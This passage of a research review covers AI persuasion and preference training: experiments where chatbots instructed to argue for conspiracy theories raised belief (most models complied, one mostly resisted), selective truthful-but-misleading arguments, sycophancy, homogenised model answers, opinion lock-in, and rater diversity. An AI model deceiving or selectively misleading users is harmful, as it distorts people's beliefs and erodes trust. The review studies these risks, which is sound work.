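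The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of conversations, GPT-4o did not argue for the theory, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points in these conversations. In the rest, GPT-4o argued for the theory, but its effect on belief was only 64% as large as the standard version's.

The remaining effect came largely from accurate claims used selectively, as when a truthful but sycophantic chatbot reports only the facts that suit the user. The most accurate quarter of conversations still raised belief by about 11 points in each of the first two experiments and by 5 in the third. Instructing a chatbot to be accurate is therefore a more reliable way to stop it from making things up than to stop it from misleading people.

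Accuracy mattered more here than in the political experiments, where making things up gave no advantage. This is plausibly because people on either side of a dispute over taxes or housing can draw on plenty of true facts, while someone arguing that the moon landing was faked has few.

### Safeguards in the model and in the prompt

An instruction to be accurate has almost no drawbacks, but it protects people only if the operator includes it. Someone who wants to spread a conspiracy theory will leave it out, so protection against deliberate misuse has to come from the model itself or the company that runs it.

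GPT-4o's built-in safeguards gave no measurable protection. The standard version complied as often as the version the researchers had further trained to remove those safeguards, and it raised belief by a similar amount. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 also complied in most cases.

GPT-5.2 received the same permission to lie but argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in 15.6%. Most of this resistance probably came from training, since a filter that only blocks bad answers would not produce counterarguments. A capable model can therefore resist such instructions by default. Costello and colleagues could not determine whether human feedback taught it to, because they compared finished products and could not see how OpenAI had trained GPT-5.2. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

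Correction can undo persuasion, but only after someone has been misled. Everyone who had heard a chatbot argue for a theory then read that it might have used false information, and talked to a second chatbot that rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief dropped by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. The participant who had reached 99% confidence about the aircraft finished at 10%. Conditions were close to ideal because the correction came within minutes and the second chatbot had the full transcript of the first conversation. Outside the experiment, someone who had been misled would need to suspect a problem before looking for a correction.

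### Outside the laboratory

The effects lasted longer in some studies than in others. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions remained after a month, while the reduction in conspiracy beliefs hardly faded in two months. Perhaps people remember a specific rebuttal longer than a general argument for a policy, but the studies differ in too many ways to establish that. Nobody knows how long the false beliefs from the 2026 experiments would have lasted, because the researchers had an ethical duty to correct them immediately.

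The harm also depends on whether people share their beliefs. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. When the chatbot had argued against the theory, the share willing to publish a post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. When it had argued for the theory, no model significantly raised that share, although three of the four raised belief. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, but the experiment did not test this with real posts.

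All of these participants were paid to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-filled political discussions with a chatbot, the kind that persuaded people most. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tests newer models against campaign advertisements and concludes that AI can be a powerful alternative. But unlike advertisements, which reach people who never asked for them, a chatbot depends on someone continuing to reply.

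According to *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a chatbot persuades people less after they are warned that it is politically biased. Opponents of a propaganda campaign could use such warnings to weaken it, but correcting false beliefs also depends on people trusting the chatbot. In the 2026 conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more shifted their beliefs further, whether towards the theory or away from it.

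## Whose judgement the feedback carries

Ordinary feedback training can settle a chatbot on one view of a contested question, even though nobody chose that view as a propagandist would. This can happen because the reward model gives each answer a single score, however much the raters disagreed.

### From a split among raters to a single answer

Readers have argued for over a century about whether the governess in Henry James's *The Turn of the Screw* sees real ghosts or imagines them. Suppose 60% of raters prefer an answer that calls the ghosts real and 40% prefer one that calls them imaginary. The reward model then scores the first answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the model gave both readings equally often before training, the ideal trained model gives them in the ratio

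majority reading : minority reading = 1.5^k : 1

where k is the optimisation pressure. The majority's reading goes to 60% of users at a pressure of 1, 88% at 5 and 98% at 10. The reward model recorded the disagreement accurately, and strong optimisation then removed it from the answers. A perfectly representative group of raters would have produced the same result. So would a group in which the 40% had simply made a mistake, because the score contains no information about why people disagreed.

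*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) uses the term "mythical user" for the imagined person whose preferences such a reward model represents. These preferences best explain all the raters' choices taken together, but they may not match those of any actual rater.

With three or more possible answers, the majority's favourite can lose. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) explains that standard RLHF works like a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many head-to-head comparisons it wins across all voters. In its example, two people rank red first, green second and blue third, while three rank blue first, red second and green third. Red wins 7 comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so training favours red although three of the five people like blue best.

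That may be a good outcome for a contested question. If blue is a one-sided answer and red sets out both readings, the averaged score favours red. But this works only if the answers that raters compare include a balanced one, and if raters don't mark it down for hedging. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also warns that rare but important preferences may disappear in the average, and that raters who understand the voting rule could gain influence through the comparisons they submit.

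### Whose opinions the models gave

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, the best-known early measurement, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They then compared the probabilities the models gave to each option with the answers of 60 demographic groups. A score of 1 means the two distributions match exactly. If 60% of people answer yes to a yes-or-no question, a model that always answers yes scores 0.6, and one that answers yes half the time scores 0.9.

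OpenAI's base model davinci matched every group in the table below better than text-davinci-003, a later model trained with RLHF:

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The match fell most for conservative and poorer people, so the later model's answers were closer to those of liberal and richer people. It fell for everyone because text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, while people within any group disagree. On contentious topics, the model's answers came close to the most common view among liberals and moderates. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, far from how liberals answered as a group.

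When Santurkar and colleagues told the models to answer as a member of a particular group, the models' answers usually matched that group's views a little better, but they still matched some groups better than others.

The groups that OpenAI's later models matched best resembled InstructGPT's raters, who were mostly young and well educated. No rater who answered a survey about their background was 65 or older, and people of that age were one of the groups that all nine models matched poorly. This suggests that the raters' views may have shaped the models' answers, but OpenAI had not published who rated answers for its commercial models. AI21's feedback-trained model also stayed close to its base models, so feedback doesn't automatically cause the shift. Multiple-choice questions also give a model no room to explain that people disagree, which a chatbot can do in conversation.

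Robert Kirk and colleagues compared training stages in 2023 and found that RLHF made models' answers less varied than supervised fine-tuning did, but also helped models handle unfamiliar inputs. A 2024 survey of the field, *RLHF Deciphered*, listed low variety as a known characteristic of RLHF models.

### Similar answers from different models

If each company's model tended to repeat its own answer, people who used different chatbots would still see different ideas. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested whether answers differ between models. They took 100 open-ended requests from real users and collected 50 answers to each from 25 models. They measured similarity by converting each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists, with 1 meaning identical.

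Answers from the same model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. Most models usually wrote that time is a river when asked for a metaphor about time.

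*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these figures exaggerate the problem. The original paper compared them only with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be far more alike. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and comparing it to a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of same-request pairs from one model exceeded 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. So the models do repeat themselves, but a large part of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question.

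The time metaphor was also an unusually favourable example, because its answers were among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. They don't dispute that answers about time are concentrated. They found the river in 81% of answers from 15 newer models and in 90% of the answers they re-examined from the original study.

Neither team knows whether people's answers would vary more. The river is among the oldest metaphors for time, so many people might choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot study to find out, but suspected that language models had written most of the answers they paid people to write, and discarded them.

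Jiang and colleagues did not establish why the models are alike. Shared training text, training on one another's output and preference training are all possible causes. The researchers did find a weakness in reward models that could contribute. They had 25 people rate each answer in a large set, and the reward models' scores tracked the average human rating less closely when answers were similar in quality or when people disagreed. If people like two answers equally and the reward model scores one higher, training will favour that one for no good reason. The weaker correlation is probably partly statistical, because correlations usually weaken when the items being compared differ less.

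### From similar answers to similar beliefs

Uniform wording doesn't have to produce uniform beliefs. People can receive the same slogan for their phone cases without believing anything new, and people who read the same account of a political dispute may reject it for different reasons. There is also much less evidence about beliefs than about wording. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, talking to an ordinary chatbot brought people's decisions closer together, but partly because they learned relevant facts, which is a good reason to converge.

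Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose a way people could converge on something false as they and the models learn from each other. Suppose a user tells a chatbot what they believe and the developer trains the next version on such opinions. The user hears their own view back, takes it for independent confirmation and becomes more confident. The version after that learns from this greater confidence, so each round counts the same evidence again.

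In their mathematical model, many users and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. The users keep collecting evidence of their own, but the group still fails to reach the truth if

number of users × AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI > 1

A trust of 1 means taking the other side's stated confidence at face value, and 0.1 means counting a tenth of it. With 100 users, trust levels just above 0.1 on both sides are enough to bring the product of the two trust levels and the number of users above 1. When this product was 1.1, every simulated group settled on a false value, and when it was 0.9, the groups moved towards the truth.

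With millions of users, the condition is easy to meet if the AI's trust in each user stays the same as their number grows. If the AI instead averages its users, so that all of them together count as one person, the product is above 1 only when users give the AI's stated confidence more than full weight. The result depends heavily on how a developer combines the feedback, and nobody has measured the trust levels for a real chatbot.

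Qiu and colleagues also used a small language model to simulate 100 people, starting from real Reddit opinions on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an "authority" that had only summarised their own views. On every topic, their opinions converged near one extreme. However, the simulated people never received new evidence, and the same model simulated both them and the authority.

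The real data come from WildChat and cover about 838,000 conversations over a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in what users wrote. This variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. At all three version updates they could study, the trend turned downwards on their main measure. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to lower variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

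Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and it only weakly supports lock-in. Something else may have changed around the update dates, and the study did not trace any user's opinion into a later model. The measure also covers what people write about rather than what they believe, so someone who starts using a chatbot mainly for spreadsheets will mention fewer political ideas even if their politics stay the same.

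### Ambiguous words

A model can narrow what people think without stating an opinion, by settling what a word means. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it ambiguity collapse when a term has several legitimate meanings and a model picks one, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally settle it. Their 2026 taxonomy sorts the possible harms into three levels:

| Level | What people may lose | Example |
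|---|---|---|
| Process | Their own deliberation, practice at interpreting, and a say in what contested words mean | A judge asks ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" |
| Output | Other reasonable readings, awareness of borderline cases, and their own criteria | A manager asks which applicant is most "qualified", and the model applies criteria it doesn't state |
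| Ecosystem | Rival meanings, a common vocabulary, and tolerance of ambiguity | Researchers treat a model's labels for "toxic" posts as the truth, and later studies inherit its reading |

The question of whether a trampoline counts as "landscaping" came from an insurance dispute. ChatGPT answered yes to some wordings of the question and no to others, and gave a tidy explanation each time. Making the model more reliable would not resolve the objection, because "landscaping" has several defensible meanings and the dispute was about which one to use.

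Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to pick a meaning to be useful, and they count this choice as a problem only when it causes one of these losses. Their taxonomy is conceptual, so it doesn't show how often that happens. Replacing raters with written principles doesn't avoid the difficulty. In a test they cite, AI judges applying one of Anthropic's principles disagreed in 85% of scenarios about what benefits humanity. The researchers who ran the test wanted to tighten the rules until the judges agreed, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues think agreement could be worse because it would hide a real moral dispute.

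### The case for a wider pool of raters

Human raters also have to interpret vague words, and the fewer instructions they get, the more the result depends on who they are. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025), in *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, criticise Anthropic's researchers for letting crowdworkers in a 2022 project interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit".

Mockaitytė (2025), in *Unheard and Misunderstood*, argues that a narrow pool of raters can suppress some ways of speaking. The example is adults with ADHD, who tend to use more words than other people to tell the same story. If few raters write or think this way, a reward model may learn to score such writing low, and optimisation may then remove it from the language model's answers. A rater who must choose between two answers also can't object that both misdescribe their experience. The argument is plausible,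 but it comes from a bachelor's thesis that reviews other research and doesn't test whether any reward model penalises this style.

González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024) make the fullest case for change in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They argue that diversity can make knowledge more reliable as well as fairer, because people often notice an assumption only when someone who doesn't share it points it out. For example, primatologists long explained social hierarchies mainly through male behaviour, and the bias became apparent only when more women entered the field.

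González Barman and colleagues make four proposals. Developers should decide openly which perspectives their raters need to represent. Panels of people with varied backgrounds should write the raters' instructions and monitor how raters apply them. Raters who disagree should be able to discuss and revise their judgements. Developers should also try reward models that preserve differences, for example by training several instead of one. The proposals leave hard choices open, including which views to exclude. The researchers suggest the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a minimum moral boundary.

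Widening the pool of raters doesn't make any of them more accurate. People from 50 countries may all miss the same invented quotation. González Barman and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may suffer if raters lack expertise, and suggest giving more weight to those with relevant knowledge. But that would return influence to the well educated, and almost nine in ten of InstructGPT's raters already had a degree.

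The objection is strongest for questions with a known answer, where a minority view may be wrong and preserving it would mislead people. Even there, a diverse group of raters could make majority votes more reliable, because people with different backgrounds may be less likely to make the same mistakes, though none of these works tested that. For contested readings and value judgements, checking accuracy can't settle disagreements between raters, so the question of whom to include remains.

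### Keeping disagreement visible

Some methods use disagreement as information. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content-moderation system in which a model judges each post under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system marks the post as borderline and sends it to the people who write the policy. They also suggest training models to list the possible readings of an ambiguous request or ask which one the user means. They report no results for either idea.

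In a 2022 experiment that González Barman and colleagues cite, Michiel Bakker and others collected British participants' opinions on political and moral questions and trained a model to write statements that a divided group could accept. Participants preferred these statements to ones written by people or other models. The method uses minority views, but a reader who sees only the final statement doesn't learn what the group disagreed about.

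Changing the prompt takes much less work. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery and one that told it to avoid whatever most language models would write. Under the most effective rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance, and the share of answers that fitted no clear category roughly doubled. The researchers did not check whether the new metaphors were good.
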